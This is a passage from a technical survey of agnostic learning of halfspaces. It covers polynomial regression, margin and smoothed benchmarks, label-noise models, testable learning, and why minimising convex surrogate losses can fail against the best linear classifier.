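Step 2 is a linear program with a variable zᵢ for each example i. It minimises the sum of the zᵢ subject to zᵢ ≥ p(xᵢ) − yᵢ and zᵢ ≥ yᵢ − p(xᵢ). These constraints are linear in the coefficients of p, so a solver needs only polynomial time in the number of examples and features. Step 3 is easy because only about n thresholds give different results.

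Let g be the best halfspace, and suppose that some polynomial q of degree r approximates it, with E|q(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε. The algorithm doesn't need g or q as input.

The classifier in step 3 can be wrong on an example only if t lies between p(x) and y. If we drew t uniformly from [−1, 1], this would happen with probability at most |p(x) − y|/2. A random threshold therefore has an expected training error of at most half the average absolute error of p, and the best threshold does at least as well.

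Since p has the smallest absolute error of all polynomials of degree r, it does at least as well as q. Averaging over the training examples,

avg |p(x) − y| ≤ avg |q(x) − y| ≤ avg |g(x) − y| + avg |q(x) − g(x)|.

The quantity |g(x) − y| is 2 when g is wrong and 0 when it is right, so the right-hand side is at most 2·opt + ε in expectation. Halving it gives an expected training error of at most opt + ε/2. The output is a halfspace over the expanded features, so uniform convergence keeps its risk within ε/2 of its training error if the sample is large compared with the number of features. Repeating the procedure on fresh samples and keeping the best result on held-out data turns this bound on expected risk into one that holds with high probability.

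The proof would fail for squared error. Flipping one label changes |p(x) − y| by at most 2, but it changes (p(x) − y)² by 4|p(x)|, which can be very large. For a closely related squared-error method, Kalai and colleagues prove an error bound of 8·opt + ε, which is no better than random guessing once opt reaches 1/16.

The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·p(x)), would also work in step 2, because it is never larger than |p(x) − y| and the argument about random thresholds still holds. A support vector machine (SVM), which minimises the hinge loss, therefore has the same guarantee with a polynomial kernel, no penalty on large weights and a tuned threshold. The kernel doesn't save time, because the proof requires at least as many examples as features.

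### The degree a halfspace needs

The number of features grows like d^r, so the running time depends mainly on how large r must be. A halfspace depends on its input only through w·x, which is a single Gaussian variable when x is Gaussian. The problem is therefore to approximate a step function of one variable by a polynomial.

*Agnostic learning in (almost) optimal time via Gaussian surface area* (Pesenti, Slot and Wiedmer, 2026) gives a short proof that first smooths the step function g. It replaces g(x) with its average over noisy copies ρx + √(1 − ρ²)·z of the input, where z is a fresh Gaussian vector and ρ is slightly less than 1. The average absolute change is twice the probability that the noise moves an input across the boundary. For a homogeneous halfspace, this change is 2·arccos(ρ)/π.

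Now write the blurred function as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are the natural orthogonal polynomials for Gaussian data. Blurring multiplies the degree-j part by ρ^j, so the parts of high degree nearly vanish, and dropping everything above degree r costs at most ρ^(r+1). The total error is at most

2·arccos(ρ)/π + ρ^(r+1).

If 1 − ρ is of order ε², the first term is of order ε, and a degree of order log(1/ε)/ε² makes the second term of order ε too. Pesenti and colleagues cite an earlier construction that removes the logarithm for halfspaces, and they also cite a matching lower bound, so the required degree is of order 1/ε².

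The original analysis by Kalai and colleagues bounded the squared error and converted the result, which gave a degree of order 1/ε⁴. Ignoring sampling error, we need an absolute error of 0.02 to get within 0.01 of opt. For a homogeneous halfspace, the formula above then gives a degree of about 15,000, while the squared-error route gives about 1.6 million.

Neither degree is usable. With d = 100, degree r = 10 already gives about 4.7 × 10¹³ features, and storing them for a single example at eight bytes each would take 375 terabytes. The squared-error calculation gives an absolute error of about 0.4 at degree 10, which guarantees only that the risk is at most opt + 0.2. In the worst case, then, the algorithm proves that polynomial time is possible for fixed ε, but it is impractical at high accuracy.

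Kalai and colleagues prove similar guarantees for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere or over the corners of a hypercube. They also prove one for log-concave distributions, where the polynomial's degree depends on ε but not on d. These are distributions whose density has a concave logarithm, such as the exponential distribution or the uniform distribution on a convex body. Their result for disjunctions holds for any distribution on the corners of the hypercube. A disjunction outputs +1 when at least one variable on its list equals 1, and a polynomial of degree about √d·log(1/ε) approximates it at every corner. The regression therefore comes within ε of the best disjunction's error, in time exponential in roughly √d instead of d.

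### Getting a halfspace back

Polynomial regression is improper, since its output is a polynomial threshold function. A user who wants a linear classifier, because it is easier to store or interpret, needs something more. Tikhonov and Vasilyan (2026), in *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals*, use the polynomial only to find out which directions matter:

1. Fit a polynomial P of degree about 1/ε² by minimising the logistic loss plus a penalty that discourages P from varying in many directions.
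2. Compute the matrix E[∇P(x)∇P(x)ᵀ]. Its eigenvectors with large eigenvalues are the directions in which P varies most.
3. Lay a fine grid over the halfspaces whose weight vectors lie in the span of those directions, and return the one with the fewest mistakes on a fresh sample.

The last step is ERM by brute force. It is affordable because the penalty keeps the number of directions down to a power of 1/ε, whatever the value of d. The running time is

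d^(O(1/ε²)) + (1/ε)^(O(1/ε^2.5)),

compared with d^(O(1/ε⁴)) + (1/ε)^(O(1/ε⁶)) for the best earlier proper learner. As a function of d, it matches the improper algorithm. The resulting halfspace also nearly minimises the training error, so for Gaussian inputs approximate ERM costs about as much as accurate prediction.

Learning a halfspace takes much less computation if the guarantee allows a multiple of opt slightly greater than 1. For inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, *A PTAS for Agnostically Learning Halfspaces* (Daniely, 2015) gives an algorithm that achieves a risk of (1 + μ)·opt + ε in time polynomial in d and 1/ε, for any fixed μ > 0. The algorithm combines polynomial regression with localisation, which concentrates on examples near the current decision boundary. If opt is 5% and μ is 0.1, the guaranteed risk is 5.5% plus ε. This result doesn't contradict the lower bounds for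 Gaussian inputs, because opt is close to ½ in their hard cases.

### Competing with halfspaces that keep a margin

A different relaxation drops the assumption about the distribution and gives the benchmark halfspace less credit. Suppose all inputs have length at most 1, and consider homogeneous halfspaces with ‖w‖ = 1. For a margin γ, define

opt_γ = the smallest probability, over all w, that y(w·x) ≤ γ.

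This counts an example as an error if w misclassifies it or classifies it correctly with a margin of γ or less. The learner's own risk, which counts only misclassified examples, must be at most opt_γ + ε. If few examples lie close to the best halfspace's boundary, opt_γ is hardly larger than opt, but if many do, the guarantee may be very weak.

In *Efficient Learning of Linear Perceptrons* (2000), Ben-David and Simon proposed a benchmark of this kind and a simple algorithm for it. The algorithm goes through all small subsets of the sample, computes the largest-margin separating hyperplane for each subset that has one, and keeps the hyperplane that makes the fewest mistakes on the whole sample. Their analysis uses subsets of up to 1 + ⌈4/γ⁴⌉ examples.

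The Perceptron's mistake bound shows why small subsets are enough, and it gives a better bound on their size. Let u be the halfspace with the fewest margin errors on the sample, and set those errors aside. On the remaining examples, the Perceptron would stop after at most 1/γ² updates with a vector w that classifies them all correctly. This w is a sum of at most 1/γ² terms of the form yx. We don't know which examples these terms come from, but we can try every combination and keep the halfspace that makes the fewest mistakes on the whole sample. It makes no more mistakes than u makes margin errors.

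For fixed γ, the number of combinations is polynomial in n, with an exponent that doesn't depend on the dimension. But with γ = 0.1 and 10,000 examples, there are still about 10²⁴² ways to choose 100 examples with repetition. Ben-David and Simon show that no algorithm can be polynomial in 1/γ as well as in n and d unless P = NP, because finding a nearly best halfspace remains NP-hard when it has a margin of 1/(6√d) on every example it gets right.

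Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reduce the exponent from about 1/γ² to about 1/γ by letting the learner output something other than a halfspace. They replace the jump at the boundary with the sigmoid

1/(1 + exp(−4L·(w·x))),

which they read as the probability of predicting +1. Here L is roughly 1/γ. Minimising the error over w is still not a convex problem, but a polynomial in w·x can approximate the sigmoid, and such a polynomial is a linear function of products of coordinates. The kernel

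K(x, x′) = 1/(1 − ½x·x′) = 1 + (x·x′)/2 + (x·x′)²/4 + …

gives access to the products of every degree at once. The algorithm minimises the absolute error over all linear functions of these features whose weight vectors have squared length at most B, which is a convex problem.

The exponential cost enters through B. Each feature of degree j carries a factor of 2^(−j/2), so a polynomial with coefficients β₀, β₁, β₂, … needs a squared length of up to β₀² + 2β₁² + 4β₂² + …. A polynomial that climbs steeply near zero and then levels off has huge coefficients. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that

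B = 2L⁴ + exp(7L·ln(2L/ε) + 3)

is enough, and the number of examples must grow in proportion to B/ε². For L = 10 and ε = 0.1, this B is more than 10¹⁶². They point out that their constants are loose and that some distributions need a much smaller B, which one can choose on held-out data.

Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2019), in *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin*, return to proper learning and allow a small factor in front of opt_γ. The best w has |w·x| of at least γ on nearly all the data, so the average of (w·x)² is at least about γ². Because the inputs have length at most 1, these averages add up to at most 1 over perpendicular directions, so only about 1/γ² of the directions can have an average near γ² or above. A good part of w must lie in the span of those directions. The algorithm guesses that part from a grid, then corrects the guess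 by repeating the process on the examples it still misclassifies. This produces 2^(Õ(1/γ²)) candidates (the tilde hides logarithmic factors), one of which is good enough.

| Guarantee | Output | Running time | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| opt_γ + ε | halfspace | poly(d)·(1/ε)^(Õ(1/γ²)) | about 1/(ε²γ²) |
| opt_γ + ε | any predictor | poly(d/ε)·2^(Õ(1/γ)) | poly(1/ε)·2^(Õ(1/γ)) |
| 1.01·opt_γ + ε | halfspace | poly(d/ε)·2^(Õ(1/γ²)) | about 1/(ε²γ²) |
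| α·opt_γ + ε | halfspace | poly(d)·(1/ε)^(Õ(1/(αγ)²)) | about 1/(ε²γ²) |

The exponent disappears when α reaches about 1/γ, a factor the Perceptron achieves in polynomial time. With γ = 0.1 and opt_γ = 1%, the Perceptron guarantees an error of at most about 10%.

Diakonikolas and colleagues also give a lower bound that nearly matches the third row of the table. If a randomised version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, a proper learner with any constant factor needs time 2^((1/γ)^(2−o(1))). Their reduction turns a 3SAT formula with N variables into a learning problem with a margin of order 1/√N, so a learner that took time 2^((1/γ)^1.9) would solve 3SAT in time of about 2^(N^0.95). The weaker assumption that no 3SAT algorithm is that fast is therefore enough to rule out such a learner.

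### Blurring the benchmark

A fixed margin treats an example just inside γ as a complete failure and one just outside as a complete success. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024), in *Smoothed Analysis for Learning Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension*, use random noise to soften this. In smoothed agnostic learning, the benchmark is

opt_σ = the smallest value, over halfspaces f, of P( f(x + σz) ≠ y ),

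where z is a standard Gaussian vector. The learner sees the original data, and the noise affects only the halfspace it must compete with. An example that f classifies correctly at distance σ from the boundary counts as about 16% of an error, and one at distance 3σ counts as about 0.1%. For any fixed z, the function f(x + σz) is just f with its boundary shifted. So opt_σ is never below opt, and it is close to opt if shifting the best boundary by about σ does little harm.

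With this benchmark, L1 polynomial regression works for any inputs with sub-Gaussian tails, meaning that for every direction w, w·x is about as unlikely to be large as a Gaussian variable. For halfspaces, the number of examples it needs is d raised to a power polynomial in 1/(σε). If all inputs have length at most 1, this number does not depend on d.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues treat x as a fixed shift and approximate f(x + σz) as a function of z. They do this because z is Gaussian whatever the data look like, whereas a step has no good polynomial approximation under a general distribution of x. They then turn the result into a low-degree polynomial in x for each value of z. On average over z, these polynomials have an absolute error of at most 2·opt_σ + ε against the labels. At least one of them must therefore meet this bound, and the regression does at least as well as that polynomial.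 The threshold argument then finishes the proof as before.

The hardness proofs don't carry over to the smoothed setting because they rely on good halfspaces that small perturbations ruin. In the single-coordinate test, the good halfspace relied on a signal of one millionth. Any noticeable perturbation hides this signal, so opt_σ rises towards ½, and random guessing does almost as well. Smoothing also helps with learning intersections of K halfspaces with a margin γ, where it reduces the running time from exponential in K to K^(poly(log K/(γε))).

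Gaussian noise makes little sense for binary inputs, since it moves them off the hypercube. Kou and Meka (2025), in *Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces over the Hypercube*, instead flip each coordinate independently with probability σ. Under the same kind of assumption on the tails, the regression achieves opt_σ + ε with a number of examples that is polynomial in d for fixed σ and ε. The coordinates need not be independent, though the assumption excludes extreme cases such as all of them always being equal. When a few coordinates matter a lot, opt_σ can be much larger than opt. For example, if the label is the first coordinate, opt is zero but opt_σ is σ, so a learner that needs an error near 1% must set σ near 1%, which increases the exponent of d in the number of examples.

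### Labels flipped at random

The other way to make the problem easier is to assume that the noise is random rather than adversarial. In the simplest form of random classification noise, the true labels follow a halfspace g and each label is flipped independently with the same probability η < ½, so opt is η. Kou and Meka credit Avrim Blum and colleagues with the first polynomial-time algorithm for halfspaces under this noise, in 1996.

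Independent flips are harmless to averages. For any function φ of the input,

E[noisy label · φ(x)] = (1 − 2η)·E[true label · φ(x)].

A statistical query algorithm uses only averages, so it can divide them by 1 − 2η and then proceed as if the labels were clean. With η = 0.2, it needs about 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many examples for the same precision. If positive and negative labels flip at different rates, the averages also shift by an easily corrected amount. If the rates are unknown, the learner can try several values and compare the results on held-out data. For the same reason, the best halfspace in the earlier example with a trillion inputs is easy to find, whether or not its wrong labels are fixed in advance.

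An efficient algorithm may still need more examples than an inefficient one. *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise* (Mazumdar, Mukherjee and Vardhan, 2026) considers halfspaces that give one of the two labels to only a small fraction p of Gaussian inputs. When p is about ε, roughly d/ε examples contain enough information to learn under random classification noise, but the best known efficient algorithm needs about d/ε², and a statistical query lower bound suggests that efficient algorithms can't avoid this. If p is 1% and the noise rate η is 10%, about 92% of the examples with the rare label are mislabelled majority examples, and they come from all over the space.

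Mazumdar and colleagues show that noise concentrated near the boundary is much less harmful, even if labels right at the boundary are completely random. The mislabelled examples lie mostly near the true boundary, which is far from the origin when p is small, so they point in nearly the right direction. Averaging the examples with the rarer label recovers the halfspace's direction at the rate d/ε, up to logarithmic factors. A short search then sets the threshold.

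In Massart noise, the flip probability η(x) may differ from input to input, up to a bound η < ½. The best predictor is still g, and opt is the average of η(x). But the averages no longer shrink by a common factor, because each input has its own unknown weight 1 − 2η(x), and an adversary can choose these weights to mislead the learner. For log-concave inputs, polynomial-time algorithms still reach error opt + ε. With no assumption on the inputs, the known efficient algorithms guarantee only η + ε, which depends on the largest flip rate instead of the average. If labels flip with probability 30% on a tenth of the inputs and never elsewhere, opt is 3%, but the guaranteed error is 30% + ε.

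### Contaminated data on the hypercube

For a long time, no known algorithm could handle adversarial noise on binary inputs in genuinely polynomial time. The fast algorithms for continuous distributions rely on no thin slab of space containing much of the data. The hypercube badly violates this condition because half of its corners lie on a single hyperplane, x₁ = 1.

*A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, November 2025) solves a version of the problem in which the clean inputs are uniform on the hypercube and an adversary may replace a fraction η of the examples, including both inputs and labels. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in d and 1/ε and returns a halfspace with error η^(O(1)) + ε, where η^(O(1)) is a fixed power of η. Earlier methods for the hypercube either took more than polynomial time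 in 1/ε or could not tolerate this kind of noise.

The algorithm first identifies the coordinates with the most influence on the label. Any halfspace on the hypercube is close to one of two types. The first type depends on only a few coordinates, and linear programming on a small sample finds it. The second has a few large weights and many small ones of similar size, whose combined contribution behaves like a Gaussian variable. For this type, the algorithm treats that contribution as noise while it estimates the large weights, then fits the small weights with a hinge loss. It tries both approaches and keeps the better result.

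Parts of the procedure avoid the noise altogether. If the noise rate is far below one in m, a sample of m examples probably contains no corrupted ones, and the problem is realizable again. This requires very little noise, which is why the exponent in the error bound is so small. When the adversary changes only labels, the proof gives an error of order opt^(1/25). Even ignoring the constant factor, this is 83% for opt = 1%, and it falls below 10% only when opt is below 10⁻²⁵. Chandrasekaran and colleagues expect that the 25 can be improved. For now, the result settles what is possible in polynomial time in principle, but polynomial regression still has the better guarantee at any realistic noise rate, when its running time is feasible.

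### Checking the assumption about the inputs

Most of these guarantees assume something about the inputs, and a user may not know whether the assumption holds. High error on held-out data doesn't show that it fails, since opt might be large. Testing whether high-dimensional data are Gaussian isn't feasible, because too many distributions look similar on a sample of reasonable size.

In 2022 Ronitt Rubinfeld and Arsen Vasilyan introduced testable learning, which relaxes the requirements by allowing the algorithm to refuse to answer. If the inputs are Gaussian, it must answer with high probability. Whenever it answers, its output must have error at most opt + ε with high probability, even if the inputs are not Gaussian.

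The proof for polynomial regression shows how to do this. It used only one fact about the inputs, that some low-degree polynomial q has a small average distance from g. We can't check this directly, because we don't know g. But suppose that for every halfspace there are two polynomials of degree r that sandwich it,

q₁(x) ≤ g(x) ≤ q₂(x) for every x,

and that the average of q₂(x) − q₁(x) is at most ε for Gaussian inputs. The difference q₂ − q₁ is itself a polynomial, so its average depends only on the moments of the data, which are the averages of products of up to r coordinates. If the moments of the sample agree closely enough with those of a Gaussian, the average gap is at most 2ε on the sample too. Then q₂ is within 2ε of g on average, and the regression is guaranteed to work for these inputs, whatever their distribution.

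Aravind Gollakota, Adam Klivans and Pravesh Kothari developed this moment-matching approach. For halfspaces, the sandwiching polynomials need a degree of about 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors, so the check takes about as much computation as the regression itself. With 100 input variables and degree 10, it would compare 47 trillion moments. Assumptions about the noise are harder to check because the true labels are hidden. *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms*, by Surbhi Goel, Klivans, Konstantinos Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, addresses that problem and is listed in PMLR's *The Thirty Ninth Annual Conference on Learning Theory* (2026).

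## What is lost by minimising a convex loss in place of the error count

People rarely fit a linear classifier with the algorithms above. They usually minimise a convex function of the weights instead of the error count. This is fast, as in the news experiment, but even an exact minimiser of the convex function can have a much higher error rate than the best halfspace.

### Three convex losses

Call f(x) = w·x − t the score that a halfspace gives to x, and let z = y·f(x) for an example with label y. The prediction is wrong when z ≤ 0, and the error count charges 1 for it. A surrogate loss charges φ(z) instead:

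| Loss | φ(z) | Method that minimises it |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | support vector machine |
| Logistic | log₂(1 + e^(−z)) | logistic regression |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | AdaBoost, a form of boosting |

Each of these losses is never negative and is at least 1 when z ≤ 0, so its average is an upper bound on the error rate. (For the logistic loss, this requires the base-2 logarithm. With the natural logarithm, the loss would be about 0.69 at z = 0, but the minimiser would be the same.) All three losses are convex in z, and z is linear in w and t, so the average loss is convex in w and t and every local minimum is a global minimum. Minimising the average hinge loss is a linear program.

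The support vector machine also penalises long weight vectors, which favours large margins. Logistic regression treats the score as the logarithm of the odds that the label is +1. Boosting combines many simple base classifiers into a weighted vote, which is a halfspace whose features are the classifiers' outputs. AdaBoost builds this vote by repeatedly adjusting the weight of the base classifier that reduces the exponential loss fastest.

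### How an outlier reverses the classifier

Consider classifiers of the form sign(w·x) on the real line, with no threshold. Put 90% of the data at x = 1 and 10% at x = −20, all with label +1. Any positive w makes errors on 10% of the data, and any negative w on 90%. The average hinge loss is

L(w) = 0.9·max(0, 1 − w) + 0.1·max(0, 1 + 20w).

The slope of L is −0.9 for w < −0.05, where only the first term changes, −0.9 + 2 = 1.1 between −0.05 and 1, and 2 beyond 1. The minimum is therefore at w = −0.05, where the loss is 0.945 and the error is 90%. At w = 1 the error is only 10%, but the loss is 2.1, all of it from the outliers.

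The logistic loss has the same problem. For any loss φ, the slope of the average loss at w = 0 is φ′(0) times the average of yx. Here that average is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, and φ′(0) is negative, so the slope is positive. Since the average loss is convex, its minimum is therefore to the left of zero. The logistic loss is smallest at about w = −0.06 and the exponential loss at about w = −0.04, so both minimisers have an error of 90%.

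A smaller group of outliers causes the same error if it is further away. If a fraction p of the data is at −D, the sign is wrong whenever pD > 1 − p, which means D above 99 for p = 1% and above 999 for p = 0.1%. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the minimiser has the wrong sign even when the loss is averaged over the whole distribution.

A threshold would solve this example, since a classifier could then label everything positive. But we can add a mirror image, so that 45% of the data is at 1 with label +1, 45% at −1 with label −1, 5% at −20 with label +1 and 5% at 20 with label −1. By symmetry the minimiser's threshold is zero, and its error is again 90%. Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012) use this arrangement in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* to show that no convex loss has a useful guarantee in terms of opt alone. For any nonzero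 opt, however small, the minimiser's error can be arbitrarily close to 100%.

Scaling every input to length 1 would also fix the original example, because it moves the outliers to −1 without changing any prediction, but it does not work in general. Suppose we measure the mirrored data in units 20 times larger, so that the points are at ±0.05 and ±1, and append the constant coordinate 1 for the threshold. After scaling to length 1, the first coordinates are about ±0.05 for the majority and ±0.71 for the outliers. Since 10% of 0.71 is more than 90% of 0.05, the outliers still outweigh the majority.

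### Calibration

There is a guarantee for surrogate losses, but it applies when the learner can choose the score at each input separately. Suppose a fraction η of the examples at some input x have label +1. A score of s then has expected loss

C(s) = η·φ(s) + (1 − η)·φ(−s).

Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, call φ classification-calibrated if, for every η other than ½, restricting s to scores that don't predict the more likely label strictly raises the smallest achievable C(s). They show that a convex loss is calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at 0 with φ′(0) < 0. All three losses in the table meet this condition. A convex, decreasing loss can still fail it if it has a kink at 0. For example, if φ(z) is e^(−2z) for z ≤ 0 and e^(−z) for z > 0, the best score is exactly 0 whenever η is between 1/3 and 2/3, so it doesn't indicate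 which label is more likely.

Write R_φ(f) for the expected surrogate loss of a predictor f, and R_φ* for the smallest value that any predictor achieves. As before, R* is the Bayes risk. Bartlett and colleagues prove that

ψ( R(f) − R* ) ≤ R_φ(f) − R_φ*,

where, for a convex calibrated loss, ψ(θ) is φ(0) minus the smallest value of C(s) at η = (1 + θ)/2. For the hinge and logistic losses,

hinge: ψ(θ) = θ,

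logistic: ψ(θ) = ½(1 + θ)·log₂(1 + θ) + ½(1 − θ)·log₂(1 − θ).

For example, suppose η = 0.7 at some input, so that θ = 0.4. The expected hinge loss is 1 − 0.4s for scores s between −1 and 1. The best score is 1, with a loss of 0.6, and every score of zero or below has a loss of at least 1. Predicting the less likely label therefore adds 0.4 to the error at this input and at least 0.4 to the hinge loss. For the logistic loss, the best score is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and predicting the less likely label adds at least 0.12 to the loss. The proof averages such comparisons over all inputs, using the convexity of ψ.

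The logistic guarantee is weaker than the hinge guarantee because the logistic ψ behaves like 0.72θ² near zero. An excess hinge loss of 0.01 limits the excess error to 1%, but an excess logistic loss of 0.01 limits it only to about 12%. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) gives a stronger logistic bound, linear in the excess loss, that applies when no input has labels close to evenly split. If η is never between 0.3 and 0.7, an excess logistic loss of 0.01 limits the excess error to about 3.4%.

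The theorem is limited because R_φ* is a minimum over all predictors. In the outlier example, the constant score 1 has zero hinge loss and makes no errors, so R_φ* and R* are both zero. For the hinge minimiser over w, the theorem gives 0.9 ≤ 0.945. This bound is nearly tight, but it doesn't help us find a good w.

One response is to enlarge the class until it nearly contains the best score function, for example with kernels or by boosting decision trees. Bartlett and colleagues point out that some of these classes have infinite VC dimension, so minimising the error count over them gives no guarantee on fresh data, but minimising a convex loss can still give one. But calibration guarantees little for ordinary halfspaces on a fixed set of features.

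### Guarantees for a restricted class

Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *H-Consistency Bounds for Surrogate Loss Minimizers*, set out to compare h with the best hypothesis in H instead. With opt_φ for the smallest expected surrogate loss in H, their bounds have the form

R(h) − opt + G ≤ Γ( R_φ(h) − opt_φ + G_φ ).

Here Γ is an increasing function that takes the place of the inverse of ψ. The terms G and G_φ are "minimizability gaps". G_φ is opt_φ minus the average, over inputs, of the smallest expected loss that hypotheses in H can achieve at each input. The hypothesis may differ from one input to the next. G is defined in the same way for the error count.

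The gaps make the bound much weaker than it seems. Since G_φ contains opt_φ, the two cancel, as *Linear-Core Surrogates* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) makes explicit, and the right-hand side becomes h's surrogate loss minus the average of the separate minima. A halfspace with unlimited weights can give any single nonzero input any score, so these minima are the same as for unrestricted predictors. G_φ is then the whole approximation error of the surrogate loss, and the bound is no stronger than that of Bartlett and colleagues. In the outlier example, G is 0.1 and the hinge loss has G_φ = 0.945. The bound on the hinge minimiser's excess error over opt is therefore 0.845, and the actual excess is 0.8.

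With bounded scores, the gap can be smaller than the approximation error, as *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention* (2023) shows for the exponential loss. If labels are deterministic and no score exceeds Λ in absolute value, every example has a loss of at least e^(−Λ), and the gap is smaller than the approximation error by that amount. The difference is 0.37 for Λ = 1, but only 0.007 for Λ = 5. Bounding the scores can also make Γ steeper. In Zhong's bounds for halfspaces with a threshold of absolute value at most B, the factor for the hinge loss is 1/B when B is below 1, because an input at the origin can't have a score larger than B.

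According to Zhong, a learner can neither estimate the gap nor reduce it by training. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses*, show what this costs. If training brings the surrogate loss within ε of opt_φ, the error exceeds opt by at most

Γ(ε) + Γ(G_φ) − G.

More computation reduces only the first term. Mao and colleagues also prove that for smooth convex losses Γ grows like a square root near zero, so a gap of 0.01 in the logistic loss can contribute about 0.12 to the bound. For piecewise-linear losses such as the hinge, Γ is linear.

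Mohri and Zhong construct smooth losses that still have a linear Γ. Each loss is a straight line of slope −1 between z = −1 and z = 1, with a curved tail at each end that matches the line's slope where they meet. On the straight part, the calculation for η = 0.7 is the same as for the hinge. These losses are easier to optimise than the hinge loss, but the bound still contains G_φ. They are also convex with a negative slope at zero, so they too fail on the outlier example.

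Refining Γ cannot eliminate the gaps. If the bound held without them and Γ(0) = 0, the hinge minimiser would always have error opt, which the outlier example disproves.

### What a margin guarantees

A useful guarantee is possible if the best halfspace classifies most examples with a margin. Suppose all inputs have length at most 1, and recall that opt_γ counts an example as an error unless the halfspace classifies it correctly with a margin above γ. Ben-David and colleagues show that the hinge minimiser has an error of at most

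(1 + 1/γ)·opt_γ.

To see why, let u be the unit vector that achieves opt_γ. Under the weights u/γ, an example with margin above γ has z > 1, so its hinge loss is zero. Any other example has z ≥ −1/γ, so its hinge loss is at most 1 + 1/γ. The average hinge loss of u/γ is therefore at most the bound above. The minimiser's average hinge loss is no larger, and its error is at most its average hinge loss.

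With γ = 0.1 and opt_γ = 1%, the error is guaranteed to be at most 11%. The Perceptron's guarantee has about the same factor. In the outlier example, dividing the inputs by 20 makes γ just under 0.05, and opt_γ is 10%, so the bound exceeds 1 and is vacuous.

Ben-David and colleagues also prove that no convex loss can do much better. For every convex loss there are datasets on which the minimiser's error is at least about half the hinge bound, or ½ if that is smaller. Their construction has three groups of points on a line. For γ = 0.1, we can use:

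- 1% of the data at −1, with label +1;
- 5.4% at −0.1, with label −1;
- 93.6% at 0.1, with label +1.

A halfspace with its boundary at zero misclassifies only the first group. With weight 10, it has a hinge loss of 11 on each example in that group and none elsewhere, for an average of 0.11. Giving every input the score +1 results in a loss of 2 on each example in the second group, for an average of 0.108. This average is the minimum, so the hinge minimiser labels everything positive and has an error of 5.4%.

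Some convex losses are much worse than the hinge. Ben-David and colleagues' lower bounds grow in proportion to 1/γ for the logistic loss, 1/γ² for the squared hinge loss and e^(1/γ) for the exponential loss. With γ = 0.1, minimising the exponential loss can lead to an error of 12.5% even when opt_γ is below 0.01%. Calibration barely separates the logistic and exponential losses, since ψ(θ) is about 0.72θ² for one and 0.5θ² for the other when θ is small. What matters with a fixed class is how fast the loss grows on badly misclassified examples. (Gaussian or log-concave inputs rarely produce extreme outliers, and better guarantees hold for them.)

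### Random label noise

The failures so far depend on adversarially placed examples. Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, show that independent random label flips can be enough. Their dataset has four examples in the plane, all with label +1. With a suitable small γ, they are

(1, 0), (γ, −γ), (γ, −γ) and (γ, 5γ).

The sign of the first coordinate classifies all four examples correctly. If noise flips each label with probability 10% whenever the learner draws an example, and γ = 0.05, the homogeneous halfspace that minimises the expected logistic loss has w at about (2.9, 3.5). The repeated example has a score of about −0.03, so this classifier is wrong on two of the four original examples. Its error on fresh noisy data is 50%, while opt is 10%.

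With 10% noise, the logistic loss is smallest at a score of ln 9, or about 2.2, and a much higher score gives a large loss when the label flips. The score of the first example is w₁, so w₁ can't grow much beyond this. If w₂ were zero, the other three examples would have scores of only about 0.1. Increasing w₂ by 1 raises the score of the fourth example by 0.25 and lowers that of each repeated example by only 0.05. Because of the fourth example, minimising the loss therefore makes w₂ larger than w₁, and the repeated examples are misclassified.

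Long and Servedio prove that this happens for every continuously differentiable convex loss that never increases, has a negative slope at zero and tends to zero for large z, at any noise rate strictly between 0 and ½. The loss and the noise rate determine γ. Stopping the boosting early doesn't help, whatever the number of rounds, and neither does fixing a limit on the total weight in advance. In their experiments on a related construction with 10% noise, AdaBoost had an average training error of 33% after 100 rounds. Two variants with less steep losses, LogitBoost and MadaBoost, had errors of 30% and 27%.

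In this example, the best halfspace is also the best predictor of any kind, so the approximation error is zero. The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues still doesn't help, because the approximation error of the *surrogate loss* is large. The best unrestricted predictor gives all four examples a score of 2.2, for an average logistic loss of 0.47, while the smallest average loss of any halfspace is 0.78.

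Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, attribute the problem to linear classifiers rather than to convex losses or the algorithms that minimise them. A richer class would avoid the problem. But the class can't be the whole explanation, because statistical query algorithms can find a good halfspace in polynomial time under random classification noise, whereas minimising these losses does not find one.

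The linear loss φ(z) = 1 − z is not sensitive to random label flips. The flips shrink the average of yx without changing its direction, so if the length of w is bounded, the minimiser is the same as for clean labels. This minimiser classifies all four examples correctly. However, the loss has no lower bound, so examples far on the correct side can dominate the average too, and in the outlier example minimising it gives the wrong sign even without noise.

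### Bounded losses

The main alternative is a loss that levels off, so that no example can cost more than a fixed amount. Such a loss can't be convex unless it is constant. One choice is the ramp loss, which Zhong calls the ρ-margin loss:

φ(z) = min(1, max(0, 1 − z/ρ)).

The ramp loss is 1 for wrong predictions, 0 when z is at least ρ, and linear in between. In the outlier example, any w of at least ρ has a ramp loss of 0.1, and every negative w has a ramp loss of at least 0.9.

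Minimising the ramp loss also removes the factor 1 + 1/γ from the margin guarantee. If w is restricted to length 1 and ρ = γ, the ramp loss is at least the error count and at most the margin error, so its minimiser has an error of at most opt_γ. With γ = 0.1 and opt_γ = 1%, the guarantee is 1% instead of 11%.

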